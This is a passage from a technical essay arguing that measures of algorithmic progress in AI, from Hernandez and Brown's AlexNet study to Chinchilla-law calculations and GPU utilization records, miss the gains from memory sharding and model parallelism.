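The calculation assumes that the old layout could have trained a model with N parameters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a definition that also covers cases where it could not. They define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. If an algorithm stops improving at some level, f may be undefined beyond it, because no amount of compute would be enough. Data parallelism on real chips stops improving because memory caps N. Splitting a model therefore has a gain of 1 as long as the model also fits on a single chip, and no defined gain at losses that only a larger model can reach.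 This case rarely arises in studies of algorithmic progress, because they compare models and training recipes regardless of whether the older recipe would have fit on the hardware.

### Matching AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute it took in 2019 than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained later image models, mostly from open-source code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its top five predictions for 79.1% of test images. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

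The compute needed fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. The most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. Hernandez and Brown credited changes such as normalization, sparser layers and a better choice of model size.

Hernandez and Brown counted FLOP because FLOP had usually limited their research more than memory or communication had. That choice was reasonable for image classifiers in 2019, but the reason for it did not hold across the field. AlexNet's developers had split it across two GPUs because it was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one. Brown was also the lead author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, whose model states take up 2.8 TB.

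Hernandez and Brown listed lower precision, higher utilization and better kernels (the low-level programs that carry out operations on a GPU) among the reasons why their figure of 44 might underestimate progress in algorithmic efficiency. They also noted that contests scored by training cost capture utilization. So they seem to have regarded these gains as part of algorithmic efficiency, even though a FLOP count misses them.

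"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" counts parallelism as part of the growth in training compute, not as algorithmic progress. To estimate the growth in effective compute for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018, it multiplies a 300,000-fold increase in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain, which gives 7.5 million. It then divides the 300,000 between Moore's law and "increased spending/parallelization". If chips doubled in efficiency every two years, Moore's law accounts for a factor of about 8, which leaves roughly 37,500 for spending and parallelization together. A footnote explains that the two are combined because how many GPUs a researcher can get is mainly a financial question, while how many can productively work on one problem is a scientific question. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the 37,500 depended on being able to use more GPUs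 productively on one problem.

Their definition of effective compute also assumes that memory is no obstacle. It compares newer models with 2012 models after "scaling up", which includes more compute, the extra parameters that come with it, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". However, adding parameters beyond what one chip's memory could hold required further techniques, such as memory sharding and model parallelism.

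Hernandez and Brown suspected that their method missed the larger part of algorithmic progress, the advances that first made a capability possible. The method needs an earlier model that reached the same performance, and a new capability has none. They suggested that these advances could have contributed a factor of 100 or more. They had learning algorithms in mind, but the same argument applies to methods that made larger models possible.

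### Can a trend capture better software?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old models. They fitted a formula in which a model's accuracy on ImageNet depends on its training FLOP, the number of training images and its year of publication. They counted any improvement that FLOP and images didn't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

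That is faster than the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown, and Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations. First, AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and they found faster progress on harder targets. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%, where accuracy is how often the model's first guess is right. Second, they argue that their method captures software improvements that make better use of hardware, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN library of fast routines and DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that contains ZeRO. Hernandez and Brown ran old and new models on the same modern software, so any such improvement would cancel out.

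The argument about software is hard to reconcile with how Erdil and Besiroglu measured compute. For most models, they calculated FLOP from the architecture, the dataset size and the number of passes through the data. A faster library changes none of these, nor does it change the model's accuracy. They could also estimate FLOP from the training time, the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilization, which they often assumed to be 30% if they didn't know it. If a better library raises the true utilization from 30% to 45%, the run finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the estimate is two-thirds of the true FLOP and the model looks 1.5 times as efficient as it is. The software gain then appears in the trend, but only because the FLOP estimate is wrong. Better software could also have an indirect effect by giving researchers time to tune their models more carefully.

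### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies a similar method to text. It compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by their scores on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A simple extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency.

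Their introduction lists changes in architectures, optimizers and "software frameworks" among algorithmic improvements, and names FlashAttention as an example innovation. FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks that fit in a GPU's fast on-chip memory, instead of writing the whole table of attention scores to the slower main memory and reading it back. The result is the same apart from rounding, but it takes less time and memory.

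The statistical model, however, uses only four facts about each language model: its number of parameters, its number of training tokens, its publication date and its perplexity. It treats progress as growth in an "effective" number of parameters and tokens:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are rates of progress. N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the scaling law. If g and h are such that the effective parameters and the effective tokens each double every 16 months, effective compute, which depends on their product, doubles every 8.

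A framework that trains the same model in half the time changes none of the four facts. If the developer uses the saved time to train a larger model or to train on more text, N or D rises and the studies attribute the gain to scaling. FlashAttention could still have a small effect on the measured trend, because it makes longer contexts practical and a model that can take in more text at once often predicts the next token better.

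*Algorithmic progress in language models* also estimates how much each factor contributed to particular improvements. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's effect when the factors are changed one at a time, in every possible order. The paper attributes 56.8% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3 to more parameters, 35.9% to more data and about 7% to better algorithms.

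By a rough estimate, about 28 of the 56.8 percentage points depended on parallelism. The 2018 model, by Baevski and Auli, had about 250 million parameters. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for limited size falls from 0.57 at 250 million parameters to 0.32 at 1.4 billion and 0.06 at 175 billion. Rajbhandari and colleagues could fit at most 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB chips with ordinary data parallelism, so about half of the reduction came from growth beyond that limit. The estimate is rough because the constants come from a different study and an optimizer that used less memory would have raised the limit somewhat. Still, it is four times the share that the study attributes to algorithms.

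The 35.9% of the improvement attributed to data also required many chips. At the 40 teraFLOP/s that Rajbhandari and colleagues got from each GPU, a single GPU would have needed about 250 years to do the computation used to train GPT-3. But ordinary data parallelism can divide the text among chips, so this part of the improvement depended less on the newer methods.

The same problem affects the Transformer, which everyone counts as an algorithmic advance. The study puts its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, but warns that this may be too low if the architecture also made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. It probably did, because earlier recurrent networks had to process a thousand-token text in a thousand successive steps, while a Transformer can process all the tokens at once during training. If a developer used this advantage to train a bigger model, the study would attribute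 the improvement to scaling.

### A direct test of FlashAttention

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measured the gain from several innovations directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, and compared how many steps each version needed to reach the baseline's final loss. They had predicted a compute-equivalent gain of 1 for FlashAttention, because it doesn't reduce the number of parameters or training steps.

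| Model | Compute-equivalent gain | Time without FlashAttention | Time with FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 1.063 | 106 minutes | 83 minutes | 1.3 |
| 110 million parameters | 1.000 | 484 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.5 |

The gain of 1.063 is probably noise, because FlashAttention computes the same function as ordinary attention and the two final losses differed by only 0.005. If so, differences of a few percent in such experiments can arise by chance.

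Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless count FlashAttention among the innovations that could keep language models improving if computing power were frozen. Whether it could depends on what is frozen. If a government limited the number of chips, a company could use FlashAttention to do up to 1.5 times as much training in the same time. If the government instead limited the FLOP in a training run, FlashAttention would save time and memory, but the company could not train a better model unless it used the saved memory for something like longer contexts.

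Not all of the gains were measured in FLOP. One estimate for mixtures of experts, a gain of about 11 times, comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 (2.788 million) and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (30.84 million). GPU hours depend on utilization and number formats as well as on FLOP, so this estimate would include any benefit from DeepSeek's 8-bit training or its pipeline schedule. Measuring in FLOP would change the estimate little, because Llama, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, required between 11 and 12 times as many FLOP as DeepSeek, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

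### Gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed innovations from a small modern Transformer one at a time and compared the results. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

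The switch to the Transformer was different because its gain grew with compute. At one level of loss, Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs, and at a lower level 29 times. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers,
- 3.7 from Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data,
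- 2.6 from innovations that help equally at any scale.

The three factors multiply to about 3,360. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses. The result is very sensitive to the slopes of the two trends. Changing the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives results from 485 to 35,860.

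If the general pattern is right, memory methods contributed to measured algorithmic progress even though their own gain is 1. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the gain was therefore available only to developers who could use a lot of compute, and using it well meant training large models. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have about 10 billion parameters and need 166 GB for model states. Under the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured larger models, it would have 50 billion parameters and need 800 GB. Neither model would fit on one GPU of the time.

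Training a model at the data-parallel limit of 1.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Interpolating between the two gains on a logarithmic scale gives about 780 for a run of that size. The measured gain from algorithms therefore more than quadruples between this run and the one at 2023 scale, which requires a model that developers have to split or shard. The interpolation is crude, and developers could have spent more compute on a small model by training it on more text. Still, the example shows that a study can credit the Transformer with a gain that developers could reach only by also using other methods.

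The experiments never came near a memory limit. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and its model states take up less than half a gigabyte.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on FLOP efficiency "necessarily omits many critical innovations". Their examples include FlashAttention, which saves time and energy, and pipeline and tensor parallelism, which make large-scale training more feasible. They suggest measuring progress along several axes, "including efficiency, stability, capability, and deployment cost", but none of these obviously covers methods that make larger training runs possible.

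They also found that the rate of progress depends on the reference. In their extrapolation, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 over ordinary Transformers. The gain from sharding also depends on the reference, since it is a factor of 1 (no gain) only if the chip used for comparison has enough memory.

### Counting innovations instead of FLOP

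Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted parallelism and sharding as algorithmic innovations. The paper lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, including some that the developers inherited from earlier models. Barnett deliberately included improvements in hardware utilization and context length as well as in training loss. The table gives the number of innovations in each category and how many Barnett marked as more efficient ways to perform mathematically equivalent operations.

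| Category | Innovations | Mathematically equivalent | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 0 | Transformer, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 0 | Removing duplicate lines |
| Efficiencies | 7 | 4 | FlashAttention, selective recomputation, 8-bit training |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | Chinchilla |
| Scaling training | 9 | 9 | GPipe, tensor parallelism, ZeRO, FSDP |
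| Training | 6 | 0 | AdamW optimizer |

The largest category is "scaling training", which covers techniques for training efficiently on many chips. In all, 13 of the 36 innovations produce the same result as the method they replace, so their compute-equivalent gain is about 1. The three remaining innovations under "efficiencies" are low-precision methods, which bring the number of systems advances to 16, or 44% of the list. This count doesn't measure importance, since the Transformer and a refinement of pipeline scheduling are each one entry.

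Barnett's main question was how much compute researchers needed to develop these innovations. For each one, the paper estimates the FLOP used in the original experiments and the combined speed of the chips. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Barnett also found that limiting researchers to the compute used for GPT-2, or to eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

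Systems advances are unusual in these data because most used few FLOP but a lot of hardware. Six of the nine in "scaling training" used a negligible number of FLOP. Researchers who know that the result will be the same only have to run a few steps to measure the speed, but they need a large cluster to do it. Narayanan and colleagues tested their combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on hardware that Barnett rates at 479,232 teraFLOP/s, compared with 85 for the original Transformer. At least seven of the nine used more hardware than eight H100s provide. Including systems advances therefore makes a cap on FLOP look less effective and a cap on hardware look more effective.

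The paper uses a broad definition of algorithmic progress for its catalogue but a narrower one for the speed of progress, where it cites the finding of *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At least 13 of the innovations in the catalogue could not have contributed directly to that figure. Barnett suggests that future work estimate a compute-equivalent gain for each innovation. That estimate would be 1, meaning no gain, for every innovation in the "scaling training" category.

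### Software without systems

Ho's definition of software progress in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI also excludes systems software that only saves time or memory, although Ho mentions in a note that other definitions are possible. Ho's best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Ho finds a rate of tenfold a year puzzling. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models don't look very different as algorithms. Ho explains this by a combination of better data and innovations that help more at larger scale. Training methods changed much more than the algorithms did. A 32 GB chip can hold the model states of GPT-2, while DeepSeek needed experts spread over many servers, a two-way pipeline and 8-bit arithmetic. Because the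 efficiency gain is a ratio of FLOP, these methods can help explain it only by making the larger scale possible.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a general capability score instead of loss, calculated from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Changing the measure of performance doesn't affect how systems advances are treated, because the study still compares performance with training compute.

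Some accounts treat systems software as part of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines compute as computational resources "including hardware, software, and infrastructure", which would cover ZeRO. But the report also says that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as improve efficiency, and a method that allows much larger models might count as such an advance.

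*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates algorithmic progress shared by all developers from technology specific to each developer. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5. Developers differed by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they needed for a given capability. A company's secret could be software that keeps many more chips working on one model. The study would count the effect of that software as growth in training compute rather than as a difference in efficiency between developers.

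*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the contributions of model design and data by combining model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The model recipes cover optimizers, positional encodings, normalization, activation functions and initialization. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Such an experiment has to train every combination on hardware and software that can run them all. The GPT-2 recipe can therefore also use any advance in sharding or parallelism since 2019, so the comparison does not measure the effect of those advances.

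## What would the same loss cost if models had to stay small?

Studies of algorithmic progress compare training recipes as if any model would fit on the hardware. To see what that assumption leaves out, suppose that no model may have more than 1.4 billion parameters, the most that Rajbhandari and colleagues could fit on 32 GB chips with ordinary data parallelism, but that developers can still use as many chips and as much text as they like. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, they would need only slightly more compute to match the loss of a 5-billion-parameter model, but no amount of compute would be enough to match GPT-3's loss.

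### Matching a larger model

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the law is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

A model with 10 billion parameters would usually be trained on 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its penalty for limited size is 406.4/(10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.162, and its penalty for limited data is 410.7/(2 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.281. The loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.162 + 0.281 = 2.133.

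A model with 1.4 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.316. To reach 2.133 as well, it has to bring its data penalty down to

2.133 − 1.69 − 0.316 = 0.127.

Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.127 for D gives about 3.4 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as the larger model used. By the 6ND rule, training the small model takes 2.8 × 10²² FLOP and training the large one takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so reaching this loss under the size limit takes 2.4 times as much compute.

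| Model to match | Loss | Data penalty the small model can afford | Tokens it needs | Compute, relative to the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion on 100 billion tokens | 2.236 | 0.231 | 0.41 trillion | 1.1 |
| 10 billion on 200 billion tokens | 2.133 | 0.127 | 3.4 trillion | 2.4 |
| 20 billion on 400 billion tokens | 2.050 | 0.044 | 153 trillion | 27 |
| 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | none | impossible | |

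The small model can't match Chinchilla, in the last row, however much text it trains on. Unlimited text would shrink its data penalty to zero, but its loss still couldn't fall below 1.69 + 0.316, or 2.006. That is also slightly above GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.002, so the small model can't match GPT-3 either. Even the 153 trillion tokens in the third row are about six times what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, and the law assumes that hardly any of the text is repeated.

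### The revised fit

*Chinchilla Scaling* found two problems with the published constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting software had also stopped before it found the best values. The revised law is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153 = 2.131. Even with unlimited data, the small model's loss can't fall below 1.817 + 0.318 = 2.135, so it can't match even this model. To match a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, it needs 2.9 times the larger model's compute. To match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, it needs 45 times.

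The original constants predict a smaller compute penalty for keeping models small because they imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best. By that standard, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter is undertrained, and a smaller model trained on more text is closer to the best ratio. The revised constants imply a best ratio of about 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and their other two methods had suggested.

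The blog Educating Silicon used the revised law to calculate how much more compute models below the best size need to reach the same loss. A model half the best size needs 1.26 times the compute, and one a fifth of the best size needs 15 times. At 17.5% of the best size, the ratio of 1.4 billion to 8 billion parameters, the blog gives 66 times rather than 45, apparently because it rounds the exponents, and small differences in the constants have large effects close to the floor.

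The form of the law matters too. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the law of Hoffmann and colleagues is accurate when size and data are in balance but can be off by several percent when they are far out of balance, as they are for a small model with an enormous amount of text. The researchers, who work at Meta, propose

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E,

which makes the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model. They fitted it to their own training runs and to a public collection called Farseer. Another set of constants, for the original form of the law and a web dataset called C4, comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). The table repeats the calculation with all of them. The last column gives the largest model, at 20 tokens per parameter, whose loss 1.4 billion parameters could ever reach.

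| Fit | 5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion | Largest model it can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.1 | 2.4 | 27 | 31 billion |
| The same, unrounded | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1,250 | 23 billion |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 2.9 | impossible | impossible | 9.6 billion |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 3.1 | impossible | impossible | 9.9 billion |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 3.9 | impossible | impossible | 6 billion |
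| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.9 | 2.7 | impossible | 17 billion |

The figures for Videau and colleagues are rough because their published constants are rounded. But in every fit, the limit falls between 6 and 31 billion parameters, and the compute needed to reach the same loss goes from modest to enormous within a small range of model sizes.

The exact factors near the limit mean little. Under the revised law, the 10-billion-parameter model falls short of the target loss by only 0.004, while a 1% error in the predicted loss would be 0.02. The longest runs of Hoffmann and colleagues used 500 billion tokens, so 153 trillion is an extrapolation to about 300 times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions got worse the further it had to extrapolate from runs that used little compute to runs that used more.

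The floor is partly an assumption. Every one of these formulas includes a floor, but Videau and colleagues note that none of their runs went far enough for the loss to level off. A floor is still plausible, because a model of fixed size can hold only so much information. Educating Silicon mentions research at Meta that put the capacity of language models at 2 bits per parameter, which would be 350 MB for 1.4 billion parameters.

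### The best loss for a given amount of compute

The same law gives the loss that a fixed compute budget can reach with and without the limit. The table uses the revised constants and assumes that developers without a limit train on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training FLOP | Parameters without the limit | Loss without the limit | Loss with at most 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 2.306 | 2.320 |
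| 10²² | 9.1 billion | 2.141 | 2.215 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 2.032 | 2.169 |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.960 | 2.150 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 1.912 | 2.141 |

With the limit, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP does only as well as a run of 10²² FLOP without it. Sharding and model parallelism don't change the loss of any given model, but once runs are large enough for the limit to matter, they lower the best loss achievable with a given number of FLOP. Relative to data parallelism alone, their compute-equivalent gain is about 1.25 at 10²¹ FLOP and about 1,000 at 10²² FLOP. Slightly beyond that, it has no finite value. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer also grow with scale, but far more slowly.

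These budgets are not unusually large. The 400 GPUs that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, running at a combined 15 petaFLOP/s, could perform 10²² FLOP in about eight days.

### Larger chips and smaller optimizers

Developers without these methods would not have stayed at 1.4 billion parameters forever, so a gain of 1,000 or more depends on the alternative assumed. They could, for example, have waited for chips with more memory. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB, nine times as much as the chips of 2019, which would raise the limit to 12.6 billion parameters if activations took up the same share of memory. Under the revised law, a model of that size could match Chinchilla's loss, but it would take 65 times Chinchilla's compute and about 500 trillion tokens. If the model states could fill the whole memory, the limit would be 18 billion parameters, and matching Chinchilla's loss would take only 4.7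 times the compute and 26 trillion tokens, which is close to the amount of text that developers now use.

So a better chip raises the limit a lot, but models have grown even more. A developer restricted to 18 billion parameters could match the loss of a model with at most about 116 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection AI used twice that much compute to train Beam. The limit would also affect a mixture of experts like Beam more than these figures suggest, because it needs so much memory relative to its training FLOP.

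We can also measure the gain by how long GPT-3 would have been delayed if nobody had known how to split a model across chips. Memory per chip grew ninefold in about seven years, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. GPT-3's model states take up 2.8 TB, nearly ten times what a Rubin GPU can hold. At the same rate of growth, the first chip that could hold them would arrive around 2033, thirteen years after GPT-3. This probably overstates the delay, since manufacturers would then have had a much stronger reason to add memory.

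*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of GPU memory at about $20 per gigabyte, so 2.8 TB would cost about $56,000. With 1,024 chips, data parallelism would need about $57 million of memory, while full sharding would still need only $56,000.

Developers could also have used an optimizer that needs less memory. One that kept no running averages would need 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16, which would double the limit to 2.8 billion parameters. By the revised law, matching 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would then become possible, with 3.1 times the compute. But this is a one-time gain, and Rajbhandari and colleagues warn that optimizers with coarser statistics may not converge as reliably. If the optimizer needed more steps, the compute required would be more than 3.1 times as much.

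### Using the server's ordinary memory

Offloading is a more serious alternative. A server usually has much more CPU memory than GPU memory. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes how ZeRO-Offload, a Microsoft system, keeps the parameters and optimizer states in CPU memory. At the start of each step, the CPU copies the latest weights to the GPU, which does the forward and backward passes and sends the gradients back. The CPU then updates the weights.

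This still requires enough GPU memory for the 16-bit weights and gradients. MegaTrain avoids that by fetching each layer's weights just before the GPU uses them, as full sharding does, but from CPU memory. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 141 GB of GPU memory and 1.5 TB of CPU memory. They count 12 bytes per parameter because they leave out the 32-bit copy of the weights, so a 120-billion-parameter model needs 1.44 TB.

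The link between CPU and GPU is slow, but a large batch can keep the GPU busy during transfers. In the forward pass, each parameter requires a 2-byte transfer per batch and 2 FLOP for each token. If the GPU runs at F FLOP per second and the link carries W bytes per second, the GPU stays busy when the batch has at least F/W tokens. At 250 teraFLOP/s and 26 GB/s, that is about 10,000 tokens, or five sequences of GPT-3's length.

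*Horizon-LM* (2026), which describes a closely related system, concludes that CPU memory rather than GPU memory now sets the limit for training on one server. *OOM* (2026) trains all 35 billion parameters of a mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs. One of its test servers has 24 GB RTX 4090 cards. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states alone would need 560 GB, while four of these cards have 96 GB in total.

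Offloading would also work with data parallelism, since every server could keep its own copy of the model in CPU memory. A company could then have trained models of up to roughly 100 billion parameters without splitting them across servers. But offloading slowed training in 2019. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite a system that spent up to half of its training time on transfers between CPU and GPU. If that was typical, a fair estimate is that sharding and model parallelism made training about twice as fast for models of this size, a far smaller gain than the table of losses suggests. GPT-3 would still have been too big, since it would need 2.1 TB even at 12 bytes per parameter.

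However, offloading is also a way of laying out the same computation on different hardware. It can stand in for sharding when we estimate what sharding was worth, but not when we estimate what all the memory methods were worth together, because it is one of them.

### Small models with a lot of text

Developers now train many small models far past 20 tokens per parameter by choice. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) cites Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and OLMo 3 7B, trained on 6 trillion. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the revised law, it took 5.5 times the compute that a model with 33 billion parameters would have needed to reach the same loss with 660 billion tokens.

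Meta had a reason to use that much training compute. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a small model needs less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) showed how to choose model size and data to minimize the total compute for training and use. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, also let a small model answer the same question several times. A budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one answer from a model with 70 billion parameters or 50 answers from one with 1.4 billion. They fitted their formula to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that, on this kind of budget, the best models are much smaller than Chinchilla's ratio suggests and are trained on much more text.

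This weakens the assumption that a lower loss is always worth having. For some products, a limit of several billion parameters would do little harm. But Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any of the answers is right, so the result is useful only where someone can tell which answer is right. Their tasks were also simple enough for very small models.

Memory still mattered for these models. At 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B has 128 GB of model states, more than the 80 GB on an H100 GPU, so plain data parallelism could not have trained it on those chips. The 1.4-billion-parameter limit would also have been well below the sizes developers choose voluntarily. A model that small could not match Llama 3 8B's loss, because that loss is below the smaller model's floor.

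Developers might get below that floor by combining several small models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Each model could fit on its own chip. The researchers also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of the size. They studied training with scarce text and plentiful compute, so their results don't show how far an ensemble could go with unlimited text. But the scaling law's floor applies to a single model trained the usual way, and it may be possible to do better at the same size.

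### Memory without compute

More memory would have been of little use without more compute. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that full sharding could fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, but they expected training to take more than a year. They started from BERT-Large, a 330-million-parameter model that 1,024 GPUs could train in 67 minutes. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much arithmetic for the same text, which would take 140 days, and they expected the larger model to need more and longer samples too.

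Their estimate was optimistic by later standards. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a trillion-parameter model should be trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the 1,024 GPUs would need about 93 years. Finishing in three months would take about 380,000 of the same GPUs, and the model would still not fit in their memory without full sharding or model parallelism.

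Rajbhandari and colleagues planned accordingly and aimed for about 100 billion parameters, a size they thought the computing power of the day could handle.

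## What do records of utilization, cost and training time show?

When software finishes the same training run sooner, the FLOP count stays the same, but utilization, cost and training time change. Published utilization percentages rose until about 2024 and have since fallen, and the newest large run is near the bottom of the range. Utilization should have kept climbing if model parallelism, sharding and related methods had steadily made chips more productive. The cost of reaching a fixed result has fallen a great deal, but mostly for reasons other than these methods. The utilization and cost records are both hard to interpret because chips, clusters and models changed along with the software.

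### Utilization from 2019 to 2026

A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists the utilization of five training systems from 2019 to 2025. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the comment under a person's direction. The figures range from 30% to 55%, and the comment concludes that utilization varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Most of the figures match the developers' reports, but the first and last are misleading.

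In 2019, Shoeybi and colleagues measured a utilization of 30% of peak speed for Megatron-LM on a single V100 GPU, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model that fit on it. Across all 512 GPUs, the speed was 29.5 teraFLOP/s each, or 23% of peak. OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 took about 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, which works out to 20% of peak.

The last utilization figure is 39%, for Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025. Meta reported that it reached 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU when training the model in 8-bit precision on 32,000 GPUs. That is 39% of an H100's 16-bit peak, but only 20% of its 8-bit peak.

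| Run | Chips | Number format | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 512 V100 | 16-bit | 23% | Calculated from total speed |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10,000 V100 | 16-bit | 20% | Calculated from FLOP and days |
| PaLM, 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | Forum comment |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 16-bit | 55% | Short test at GPT-3's size |
| Llama 3, 2024 | about 8,000 H100 | 16-bit | 43% | Reported by Meta |
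| Llama 3, 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 16-bit | 38% to 41% | Reported by Meta |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 8-bit | 20% (39% of the 16-bit peak) | Calculated from speed per GPU |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% | Steady part of the run |

The percentages reported from PaLM onwards exclude the computation spent recomputing activations. Megatron-LM's 23% may include it, since Shoeybi and colleagues used activation checkpointing. If it does, the comparable figure is about 17%.

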